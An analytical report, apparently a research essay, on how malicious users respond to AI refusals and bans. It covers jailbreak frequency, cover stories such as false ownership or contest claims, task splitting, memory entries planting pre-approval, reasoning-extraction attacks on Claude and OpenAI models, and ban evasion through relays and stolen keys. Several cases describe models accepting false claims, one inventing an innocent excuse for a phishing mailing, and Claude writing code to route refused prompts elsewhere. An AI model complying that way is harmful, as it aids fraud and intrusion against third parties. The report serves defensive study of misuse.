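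A bigger problem is that most of these users are not the ones that safeguards against serious harm are meant to stop. At most 0.6% of the addresses used any of the seven jailbreaks. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged across WildChat, 88.5% were sexual. Someone who wants an erotic story may be breaking a provider's rules but has little in common with a fraudster. Anyone planning a serious crime also has good reason to avoid a chatbot whose operators publish the conversations.

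Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a different bias. It contains a million conversations from about 210,000 users, recorded between April and August 2023 on websites where people tried out and compared language models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that users tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early in them. Many of these users were probably testing the model rather than trying to get something from it, so they had little reason to continue after a refusal.

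Requests for help with hacking and similar harms are rarer in ordinary use. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) classifies 31 of 450 sampled prompts about security and privacy (6.9%) as harmful or offensive, such as requests for help attacking particular people or computer systems. These prompts could have come from 31 different people or far fewer.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and four smaller collections. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations by measures such as vocabulary and readability, although successful ones were slightly longer. The paper concludes that users don't get past a certain level of sophistication, and that developers may not face an endless arms race with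 them.

That conclusion depends on an odd definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if a filter rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a successful one if the answer was toxic too. This definition includes insults, which are unsurprisingly no more complex than other messages, but excludes polite requests for malware.

Creo and colleagues also found that the complexity of the text does not follow a power law, a type of distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. Complexity doesn't measure the number of attempts, since someone can send the same simple message ten thousand times. The finding is therefore not evidence that extremely persistent users don't exist.

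More recently, *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how users of 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M reacted to refusals. A model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Because this difference is largely due to chance, comparing what users did next shows the effect of the refusal itself. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the share of users who kept engaging by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other models showed no clear effect.

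So refusals drove away some users, but not most of them. If 60% of users would have continued after an answer, a drop of 17 points would leave 43% continuing after a refusal. For one model, refusals seemed to increase engagement, and Kireyev traced this to persistent users who retried the refused request.

These results cover all users, including those whose harmless requests a model refused by mistake. They also count users as engaged if they keep using the chatbot without repeating the refused request, such as someone who gives up on malware and asks for a recipe. People with a strong motive are probably harder to discourage than the average user, but Kireyev's data can't confirm this.

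### How much effort threat groups put into jailbreaks

Criminal and state-backed groups are closer to the users that developers worry about, and Google has described their behaviour on Gemini several times since January 2025. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) called the jailbreak attempts "basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to TechTarget, the attempts failed, and Google had seen no "original or persistent attempts" to attack the model through prompts. Fortune (2025) describes a group that tried several published jailbreaks to make Gemini write Python code.

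This doesn't necessarily mean the groups lacked patience. Google mostly saw them researching targets, security weaknesses and similar topics, and less often saw them trying to get around Gemini's safeguards. A group that can get most of what it wants with ordinary questions has little reason to spend a week on a jailbreak.

By November 2025 Google was reporting more flexible behaviour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group claimed to be competing in a hacking competition and got useful help. It then reused the excuse for many other requests. An Iranian group that met refusals tried several cover stories, including posing as a student working on a final project.

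The Chinese group appears to have succeeded after a single refusal, so we know that it was willing to try again at least once, but not how long it would have persisted. The same problem affects any record from a period when safeguards were weak, including the jailbreak forums of 2023. People made few attempts partly because they needed few, so a company that strengthens its safeguards may see more attempts per user even if the users haven't changed.

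Google's 2026 reports contain larger numbers. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for break-ins. Gemini refused to produce the tools that violated Google's policies. The group was clearly a persistent user, but Google does not say how many requests Gemini refused, and much of the activity may not have needed a jailbreak. Google also found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently for adversarial distillation.

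In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. That number reflects how much work the group gave the model, not how many times it tried to get past a safeguard. Google does not mention how many of the prompts the model refused. The jailbreaks in the same report are still simple. One group, for instance, told Gemini to act as a security expert examining a router.

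Threat groups therefore seem to have put much more effort into using AI than into breaking its safeguards. Google can see only part of this activity, since a group that finds Gemini too strict may take the requests it refuses elsewhere. Prompt logs that security researchers at Cisco Talos recovered from attackers can show a sequence of refusals and retries in more detail, but not how common such sequences are.

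Automation will make counts of attempts harder to interpret. The November issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes threat actors increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. If software writes the messages, a user may need only an afternoon and a few dollars to make a thousand attempts. The user's hours or spending would then measure persistence better than the number of messages.

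### The likely shape of the distribution

Effort is probably very uneven, with most people making few attempts and a small number persisting much longer. The best evidence comes from the jailbreak forums, where the same data cover people who posted once and people who continued for months. The threat reports show that very persistent groups exist but not how rare they are, and the averages from the chat logs don't capture the extremes.

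Ordinary chatbot use has a long tail too. In WildChat, about 41% of conversations went beyond one exchange (a message and its answer), and 3.7%, or one in 27, went beyond ten. If people had been equally likely to stop after every exchange, only about one in 7,500 would have gone beyond ten. Criminologists find a similar concentration among offenders, a few of whom commit a large share of crimes. Malicious use of AI is probably concentrated in the same way.

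The sources don't establish how thick the long tail is, because they use different units. Shen and colleagues count posts, Zhao and colleagues count uses of a known prompt, and Google's figures mostly describe the volume of work. None of these measures converts easily into the hours an expert tester spends on a safeguard.

The least and most persistent users can be roughly compared with the AI Security Institute's expert, who needed seven hours. Pasting a copied jailbreak four or five times takes a few minutes. At the other extreme, a person who spent just one hour a week on jailbreaks for 100 days would put in about 14 hours, twice the expert's time.

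People with harmful plans who would try for more than a few minutes fall between these extremes, and they matter most for risk. Forums and chat logs don't show how many there are, because most users there seem to want entertainment or erotica, and threat reports leave out nearly everyone who quit early. The companies have much better data. For each kind of misuse, they could publish how many banned accounts had made one or two refused requests, how many had made ten, and how many had made hundreds. Neither Anthropic's study of 832 accounts nor Google's descriptions of threat groups includes such a breakdown. Such a breakdown would still miss people the companies never detected, and it would count accounts rather than people unless the companies first linked accounts belonging to the same person.

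## What do they change when a model refuses?

When a model refuses, most of the malicious users whose conversations researchers have read change their justification for the request rather than their technique, claiming to own the target, to have permission, or to be taking part in a contest. A few well-funded organisations instead test thousands of techniques to find the ones that still work. No source measures how common each approach is.

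### Claims of ownership and permission

Coding tools such as Claude Code log a user's prompts on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of logs and other files recovered from attackers' machines. The attackers mostly just claimed that they were allowed to do the task, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding of requests or other sophisticated tricks.

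Users often claimed to own the equipment, one of the most common claims. Other users presented the task as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers attack systems set up for practice. One Chinese-speaking operator kept mentioning such a contest while an AI assistant looked for ways to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. The assistant took more than 4,200 actions for this operator over two sessions.

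These claims work because many hacking tasks are legal if the owner agrees. A company that tests its own website needs much the same help as someone breaking into it, and the model usually can't check who owns a server. Anthropic met a similar problem in biology, where its classifiers let through most of the work that two researchers did on toxins, because such work can lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic concluded that it needs information about the account and the institution behind it, because it can't reliably infer intent from highly technical requests.

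In one Talos case, a single false claim reversed the model's judgment. The operator of a bulk-mail platform wanted to send account notices to millions of people, supposedly from a social network called Tubely. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for Tubely and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator argued that the mailing was legal, but the model kept its main objection. Then the operator claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users and that the addresses were theirs. The model accepted this without evidence and even made up an innocent explanation for the names of the address files, which pointed to other companies.

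Some refusals held. A model declined to run a published attack against a live website for a Brazilian operator and asked for written authorisation. It also recognised a fake personnel form as a way of stealing passwords. But in other sessions, the same operator got help attacking a site's passwords after briefly claiming to own the site. This inconsistency means people can succeed by asking again with a slightly different story.

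Talos describes individual cases but does not report how often the models refused, or how often a false claim got a model to help after it had refused. Its sample also leans towards careless people, since a careful attacker would try not to leave logs for researchers to find. A few of the people in it may have been honest security testers. Still, Google's threat researchers independently saw Chinese and Iranian groups use similar cover stories, so the pattern is probably real, at least for hacking.

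A false claim takes seconds to type, so the AI Security Institute's seven-hour result for biology is a poor guide to how long a safeguard would have delayed the people in the Talos study. Such a claim probably helps less against a classifier that blocks a topic regardless of who is asking.

### The operator who kept arguing

One person in the Talos study, who knew little about programming, wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many hijacked devices. They first asked for a way to stress-test the protections on a home network, and after some questions about the target, the model built the basic tool.

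The model started to object only later, as the operator asked for changes and the real purpose became clearer. The operator mentioned Android televisions, and large numbers of devices began to connect. Talos estimates that the operator already controlled nearly 2,000 of these televisions.

In the long argument that followed, the operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the suspicious addresses only imitated real traffic. The model kept objecting. The operator persisted but hardly adapted, repeating much the same story throughout.

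The refusals still had some effect. The operator couldn't repair or improve the tool alone, so every fault meant another attempt to persuade the model. A more skilled person could have taken the basic tool and done that work without the model.

The operator's most important success in this case came before the model had refused anything. Counting refusals misses this and makes the operator appear to have been failing for most of the conversation. The model had little or no indication at the start that televisions were involved, so training it to refuse better might not have helped. A safeguard that rechecks the whole conversation as new facts emerge would at least have stopped the later improvements sooner.

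### Avoiding the refusal altogether

Some users arrange their work so that the model has little reason to refuse. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, used the memory that an AI tool reloads for each session to store a claim that every target was approved in advance. The fraudster then did not have to make the same argument every day.

Others split a task into parts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked for coding help one step at a time after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests for malware. Each step may look like ordinary programming, and the operators can put the pieces together themselves.

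The most developed example from Talos is Hephaestus, a hacking framework used in several campaigns over months, mainly against targets in Southeast Asia. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job described in neutral language. None of the agents had the full plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

Hephaestus had adapted to safeguards before it sent its first request, so its adaptivity would not show up in a count of refusals. A provider that looks for misuse by counting refusals per account would miss this kind of misuse for the same reason. Account-level reviews should work better, unless the operators spread the parts over several accounts or providers.

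### A trial of twelve thousand techniques

The most systematic adaptation in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes from AI companies that want to copy Claude. They want its reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Exact notes are better training material than summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which models trained on another model's exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries of it.

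One lab, which Anthropic does not name, tried more than twelve thousand techniques on Claude and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Because it tried so many, it could tolerate a very high failure rate. If only one in a thousand had worked, it would still have had about twelve. The search was also small by the standards of these campaigns. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate twelve thousand requests take about six minutes.

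A technique that worked once in the trial may have succeeded by luck and could fail most of the time afterwards. Anthropic doesn't report how many techniques worked or how reliable they were in the larger campaign.

A safeguard's average success rate is a poor measure of how well it stops such an attacker. The lab can drop the thousands of techniques that failed and use the best one for all its later requests. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of techniques may therefore delay the lab only until it finds one that works.

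Most criminals would gain less from this approach. The lab wanted the same thing from every request and could easily check each response for it. A fraudster who needs one convincing letter has little reason to test thousands of ways of asking.

### How extraction techniques changed

Some early attempts to get Claude's reasoning were simple. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had given. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another organisation had Claude translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

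Anthropic also tries to keep customers from seeing Claude's full reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to it, which Anthropic's systems can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new conversation. DeepSeek used the same method. Anthropic has since strengthened its classifiers and, with Claude Fable 5.1, stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common way to expose it.

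Anthropic doesn't date most of these techniques, so the simple and sophisticated ones may have overlapped. But replaying a coded reference makes sense only if the provider hides the reasoning, so that technique must have been a response to the defence. The defences didn't make DeepSeek stop. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek's campaign, and in July it observed over 12.1 million in two weeks.

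OpenAI faced a very similar campaign that summer. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model write it out in another. According to OpenAI, they did not break the encryption.

The campaign began on 1 July with a few requests. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The campaign was clearly persistent, but hardly any of its accounts needed to look persistent, because users averaged only about four attempts each over the two busiest days.

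OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, according to Johnson, published no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Anthropic separately found that Moonshot used the same technique, which makes the attribution more plausible but doesn't prove it, since DeepSeek used the technique too.

OpenAI banned the accounts and closed the path that let users decode reasoning from one conversation in another. It also began holding back answers mid-generation if they might expose reasoning, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes further layers of defence. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of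 the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

If the remaining successes are random, an attacker now needs about 500 requests for each piece of reasoning instead of about two. That would make copying a model at scale far more expensive and much easier to detect. But the 0.2% could come from one technique that works reliably while all the others fail. A lab that screens thousands of techniques would then have a good chance of finding it, and after that would spend little more than before. The average also covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought to test.

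### AI makes adapting cheaper

Adapting used to take skilled labour. Espionage groups built their own malware, and each time security companies learned to detect it, the groups' programmers had to rebuild it, which took time and money.

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to automate much of this work. The agents rebuilt the group's malware until security products no longer detected it, and each new version then went to servers for victims' computers to download. The people in the group stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

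The agents were adapting to antivirus software, not to Claude's refusals, so the case is weak evidence about what the group does when a model refuses. It does show that a malicious user can have an AI system do the adapting, as long as the system can check whether each change has helped.

AI also helps less skilled people adapt. The Brazilian operator in the Talos study often had to ask how to run the code the AI had written. When a website's firewall blocked one of the operator's tools, the AI disguised the tool's traffic without the operator having to work out a solution or learn anything about firewalls.

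The same loop would be harder to run against a hosted AI model. An attacker can test malware against a copy of a security product as often as necessary, possibly without the vendor noticing. Every test of a jailbreak on Claude or ChatGPT goes to the provider, which can record it, learn from it and ban the account. An attacker could practise on an open-weight model instead, but a jailbreak that works there may fail against a commercial model protected by classifiers.

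Companies already test their own safeguards with automated attackers that adjust after each refusal, so the method is no secret. The attackers best placed to copy it are those with many accounts and a clear way to tell whether an attempt worked, such as the labs that extract reasoning. For everyone else, detection and bans probably limit how many times they can try more than the effort of writing new prompts does.

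### Do capable attackers hold back their best jailbreaks?

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some capable attackers are probably saving their best techniques. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and block. Models are also improving quickly, so a jailbreak that still works next year could be worth much more than it is today. If these attackers are holding back, the simple methods in threat reports would make them look less able than they are.

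The essay makes the trade-off precise with a small model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to the jailbreak's value, equal to its value today. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect a value of

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

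where immediate use is worth 1. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth if it did. The expected value is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled in measurements by the evaluation group METR. This gives the following results:

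| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 1.0 |
| 3 months | about a day | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 7.8 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life exceeds about three months, and even at six months the gain is small enough that a criminal who needs money soon would probably ignore it. The five-year row matches an estimate, cited in the essay, of how long secret flaws in ordinary software typically survive. Jailbreaks probably have a much shorter life, because an AI company can change the safeguards on its own servers for every customer at once, while many computers run old software for years.

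The OpenAI case suggests that some techniques last less than three months. The campaign began in July. In August, according to The Hacker News, researchers from three organisations published a closely related weakness in Claude, Gemini and GPT models. By the end of September, OpenAI had fixed its version of the weakness. An attacker who had found the technique in June and saved it for a better model would probably have lost it. But this is one case, and a biased one, because undetected jailbreaks can't appear in the evidence.

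The result also depends heavily on how the value of a jailbreak grows. If value doubled each time capability doubled, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would do best to wait forever, and any other attacker would do best to use theirs at once. The essay acknowledges that value could grow faster or slower than it assumes, so its estimates of waiting times are much less reliable than its general point that durable jailbreaks are worth saving.

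Better models also tend to come with better safeguards. The essay's half-life accounts for the risk that a jailbreak will fail on later models, but it spreads that risk evenly over time. Much of the risk may fall on the day of the release the attacker has been waiting for. Zhipu found Fable's defences against hacking requests much harder to overcome than those of an older Claude model.

Attackers may also be able to replace a jailbreak, since Davies reports that the AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. A team that can find a new jailbreak in a day loses little by using the one it has, but a jailbreak that took six months to find would be well worth protecting. Hoarding may therefore become more common as safeguards improve, just when time-to-failure results begin to look reassuring.

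An attacker may not have to choose between using a jailbreak and saving it. A spy who uses one for a few important requests a month could benefit now and still have a good chance that it will keep working. The essay mentions limited use as a possibility, but its formula assumes that the attacker chooses a single moment. Limited use would also leave few traces, so threat reports could understate what such a group can do even if it isn't saving the jailbreak for later.

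The behaviour of known attackers gives little evidence that hoarding jailbreaks is widespread. The lab that tested twelve thousand techniques used the successful ones in a larger campaign instead of saving them, though its incentives differ from a spy's because training data is useful straight away. The simple claims in the Talos study could come from people who were saving better techniques, but they fit at least as well with people who had none or didn't need them. Some well-funded groups may well have jailbreaks in reserve, but it seems unlikely that most of the people in threat reports do.

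The essay's related argument about newcomers is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to have a secret stockpile. Some skilled hackers may not bother with jailbreaks today because current models can't do much for them. They already have most of the skills needed and could start once a model becomes useful enough. The next model's attackers could then be considerably more adaptive than those in the 2026 logs, even if none of the current attackers had changed.

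## What do they do after their accounts are banned?

Many of the organised users in Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports came back after a ban, sometimes within days. They opened new accounts or used other people's. Neither company has published the share of banned users who return, so these cases can't show how common returning is.

### A platform for virologists

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, although they planned to do the work at a military institute.

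According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with these requests. The company investigated anyway and found the platform behind them, which gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which does not store the content of conversations. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through invented identities and grey-market resellers.

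Anthropic banned all the associated accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

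The platform already had a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After the ban, Anthropic saw the developer direct biology prompts to more permissive models and test the new routing with prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

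Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could put them at risk. The case is therefore good evidence of how a determined operator responds to a ban, but weak evidence of how someone planning an attack would respond. The scientists needed little persistence of their own because the operator restored their access. Their chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results.

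The operator got around the ban with new accounts, and the platform seems to have lost a few days. The classifier still applied to the new accounts because it checks the content of a request, whoever sends it. It stopped Claude from helping with the most sensitive requests, at least those it recognised, so the developer had to find another model for them.

### Networks with thousands of accounts

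The AI companies that copy Claude prepare for bans by keeping many accounts at once. The nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Alibaba apparently had its second pool ready when Anthropic banned the first, so the ban interrupted it only briefly.

For four companies, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate the average number of requests per account per day, shown in the last column.

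| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 273 | over 3 million | 10 days in June 2026 | about 1,100 |
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | its busiest day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

These figures are rough because some accounts were probably idle part of the time. Moonshot's average is the least certain because it covers only requests that Moonshot's customers sent to its Kimi models and that Moonshot secretly passed to Claude. The same accounts may also have carried other traffic.

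Still, the differences are large enough to matter. An account that sends 1,100 requests a day stands out, but one that sends six or 13 looks like an ordinary customer's. A bigger network also loses less from each ban. One ban would remove about 0.4% of Zhipu's network but only 0.02% of Moonshot's, so a provider that bans such accounts one at a time will hardly slow the company behind them.

Individuals do the same on a smaller scale. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news for videos and livestreams. Anthropic expected this person to try to open more accounts after the ban, so it based its detection on the operation's habits, which are harder to change than an e-mail address.

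### How reseller relays absorb bans

Many of these networks belong to reseller relays, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". A relay's operator opens accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or buys stolen API keys. The operator then sells access to people who can't get an account themselves or don't want one in their own name.

Some operators charge customers for access to Claude, then record the conversations and sell the transcripts as training data, often without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts from such vendors. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the transcripts more than the subscription fees.

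A relay makes a ban cheap because it spreads the cost over many customers. If a dozen people share a $6 replacement account, a ban costs each of them 50 cents, which the operator can include in the price. The customers may not notice the ban, since the relay can send their next request through another account. Someone banned from a personal account would have to find a new e-mail address, phone number and payment card, and might decide not to bother.

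The ban also doesn't single out the person who caused it. The relay account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application had more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the ban removed them all from that account without identifying any of them. The operator had created the account shortly before use, with a randomly generated e-mail address, and logged in through proxies that an already banned account farm had also used. The same business may therefore have survived the earlier ban, although unrelated operators can also share proxies.

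When companies share a relay, a provider can also disrupt several of them at once by taking down one network. Some of Alibaba's accounts, for example, carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The disruption may not last long if other relays can take on the companies' requests.

People who turn to a relay after a ban also risk being defrauded. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Such fraud probably makes relays less attractive to cautious users, but Anthropic's cases don't show how many people it puts off.

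### Stolen keys

A person with a stolen API key doesn't need an account. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties in the spring of 2026 used only stolen keys for a month, which a purpose-built program found in publicly accessible software. The program rotated between keys so that the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with the legitimate owners' requests. Losing one key would have mattered little as long as others still worked. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14.

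Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of the criminals continued to develop a shop for stolen payment cards. A separate Russian-speaking group had tools that switched to a victim's keys automatically. That group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

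The month and the three weeks show how long people could work without an account of their own, not how long they took to return after a ban. A provider would find it hard to shorten those periods with bans alone, because the account belongs to a paying customer who has done nothing wrong except, perhaps, leave a key exposed. The provider can disable the key, but the leak may remain. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, malware that remained on the victim's computer sent the new login details to the thieves after the victim reset the account.

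In December 2024, Microsoft sued over a similar business on its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed login details, got around the service's safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

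Microsoft reported that some members published personal details of its lawyers, while others wrote to the lawyers and blamed fellow members. A lawsuit may deter some people whom a ban would not, because they fear prosecution more than losing an account. But the quarrel doesn't show that the members stopped, and few providers could afford to sue every reseller.

### Repeat offenders in OpenAI's reports

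OpenAI has described several influence operations that returned. One of them, a Russian operation it calls Stop News, appeared in its October 2024 report and again a year later. It seemed to be the work of a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Russian businesses. By the second report, the operators were still writing for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, but they used ChatGPT to make far fewer images and to write more scripts for short videos. They also had it write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

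The ban may have contributed to the change. OpenAI cites the French government agency VIGINUM, which found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. The operators may have learned that the images gave them away. But AI video tools also improved during that year, so they might have moved to video anyway.

STORM-2035, an operation probably linked to Iran, returned after OpenAI banned its accounts in August 2024. The original operation had produced material for X, Instagram and several websites. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that the new accounts were writing only short comments for X, about a dozen at a time, which typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. The ban may have made the operation much smaller. But OpenAI thought the operators were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate. If so, other parts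 may have continued on accounts OpenAI hadn't found, or with another company's model.

Large scam centres also tend to start again after a disruption and change some of their habits, probably to avoid detection. After WhatsApp shut down the fake investment groups of one centre that likely operated from Cambodia, the centre used ChatGPT to write messages for its victims that blamed a competitor for false reports.

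Some malicious users abandon their accounts before any ban. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary e-mail address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then discarded it. Banning any of these accounts would not have hindered the developer.

Using short-lived accounts didn't keep the developer from being detected. OpenAI's automated detection of hacking misuse found the activity in what seemed to be its early stages, probably because the developer was asking for help with malware. OpenAI banned the accounts and had the malware removed from the website hosting it.

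OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another Russian-speaking developer, who was less cautious and used a small number of accounts to work on the same code across many conversations. Reusing accounts is more convenient because the earlier work is still there, but it leaves a longer record for investigators. The ScopeCreep developer had to explain the code again with each new account, which takes effort even if opening an account is free.

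### How often and how soon do they return?

No company has published how often banned users return, and the published cases mostly give only rough limits on how long they took. OpenAI reported STORM-2035's return about ten months after the original ban and Stop News' return a year after OpenAI's first report on the operation. Either operation could have returned within days and gone unnoticed for months. The virologists' platform is better evidence of timing because Anthropic was already watching its operator, but it is a single case, and the operator was a business with customers waiting.

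Providers also miss some banned users who return. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over signs of possible violent intentions. More than seven months later, the person linked to that account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI has a system for recognising people who open new accounts after a ban, but it told a Canadian minister in a letter that it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

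Although a second account does not by itself show that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, it shows that a provider can wrongly believe a banned user is gone, even in one of the categories it has most reason to watch. Any return rate calculated from the returns a provider recognises will therefore be too low. If 400 of 1,000 banned people return and the provider recognises 100 of them, it will measure a return rate of 10% instead of 40%. The people it recognises will probably also be less careful than those it misses.

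Threat reports have the opposite bias, since they favour notable cases such as operations that kept coming back. The two biases don't cancel out in any predictable way, so the published cases don't show how often banned users typically return. Companies could at least publish how many banned users they recognised on a new account within 30 days, with separate figures for fraud, hacking and other kinds of misuse. Those figures would give a lower limit on how many return in that time.

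Some banned users may never return because they already have what they came for, so their absence doesn't always mean the ban worked. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen had also built simulation software that worked without Claude. In such cases, only an earlier ban would have made much difference.

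### What makes returning harder

Identity checks should make it harder for banned users to open new accounts, because a new verified identity is harder to get than a new e-mail address. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of access from unsupported countries, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. It has not published how many users fail the check or how many of those come back.

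Malicious users can get around these checks. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to register and verify their Claude accounts. The criminal group that wanted the unreleased Claude model had also used automation to pass identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and sometimes took over a session after a victim had completed a genuine check. An identity check also does little against someone using a stolen key, since the key's owner may have already passed it. These checks probably work best against individuals without the money and contacts to buy a way around them.

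Another approach is to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all at once. Anthropic now tries to do this with relay networks instead of removing accounts one by one. In the dating-app case, it banned both the studio's throwaway accounts and those that employees held directly. It also found nine accounts belonging to a Russian team that had used Claude to develop software for attack drones. Eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so banning just the ninth would have left the team with eight working accounts.

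This works better when the provider finds the reserve accounts as well as the active ones, as Alibaba's second pool showed. A provider that links accounts because they use the same proxy or virtual private network may also ban people who have nothing to do with the misuse. This will happen more often if it links accounts more aggressively.

Companies also help one another find returning users. After OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own service, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. A lead from Meta helped OpenAI identify a Chinese network that argued both sides of American political disputes. OpenAI also learned from an Anthropic report that an operation on Claude was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

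Sharing information helps companies detect people who have moved or returned, but none of these cases shows that sharing made them give up. The Chinese network in OpenAI's October 2025 report kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Social media accounts may be harder for an influence operation to replace than an AI model, so reporting those accounts to the social media company could disrupt the operation more than the original ban did.

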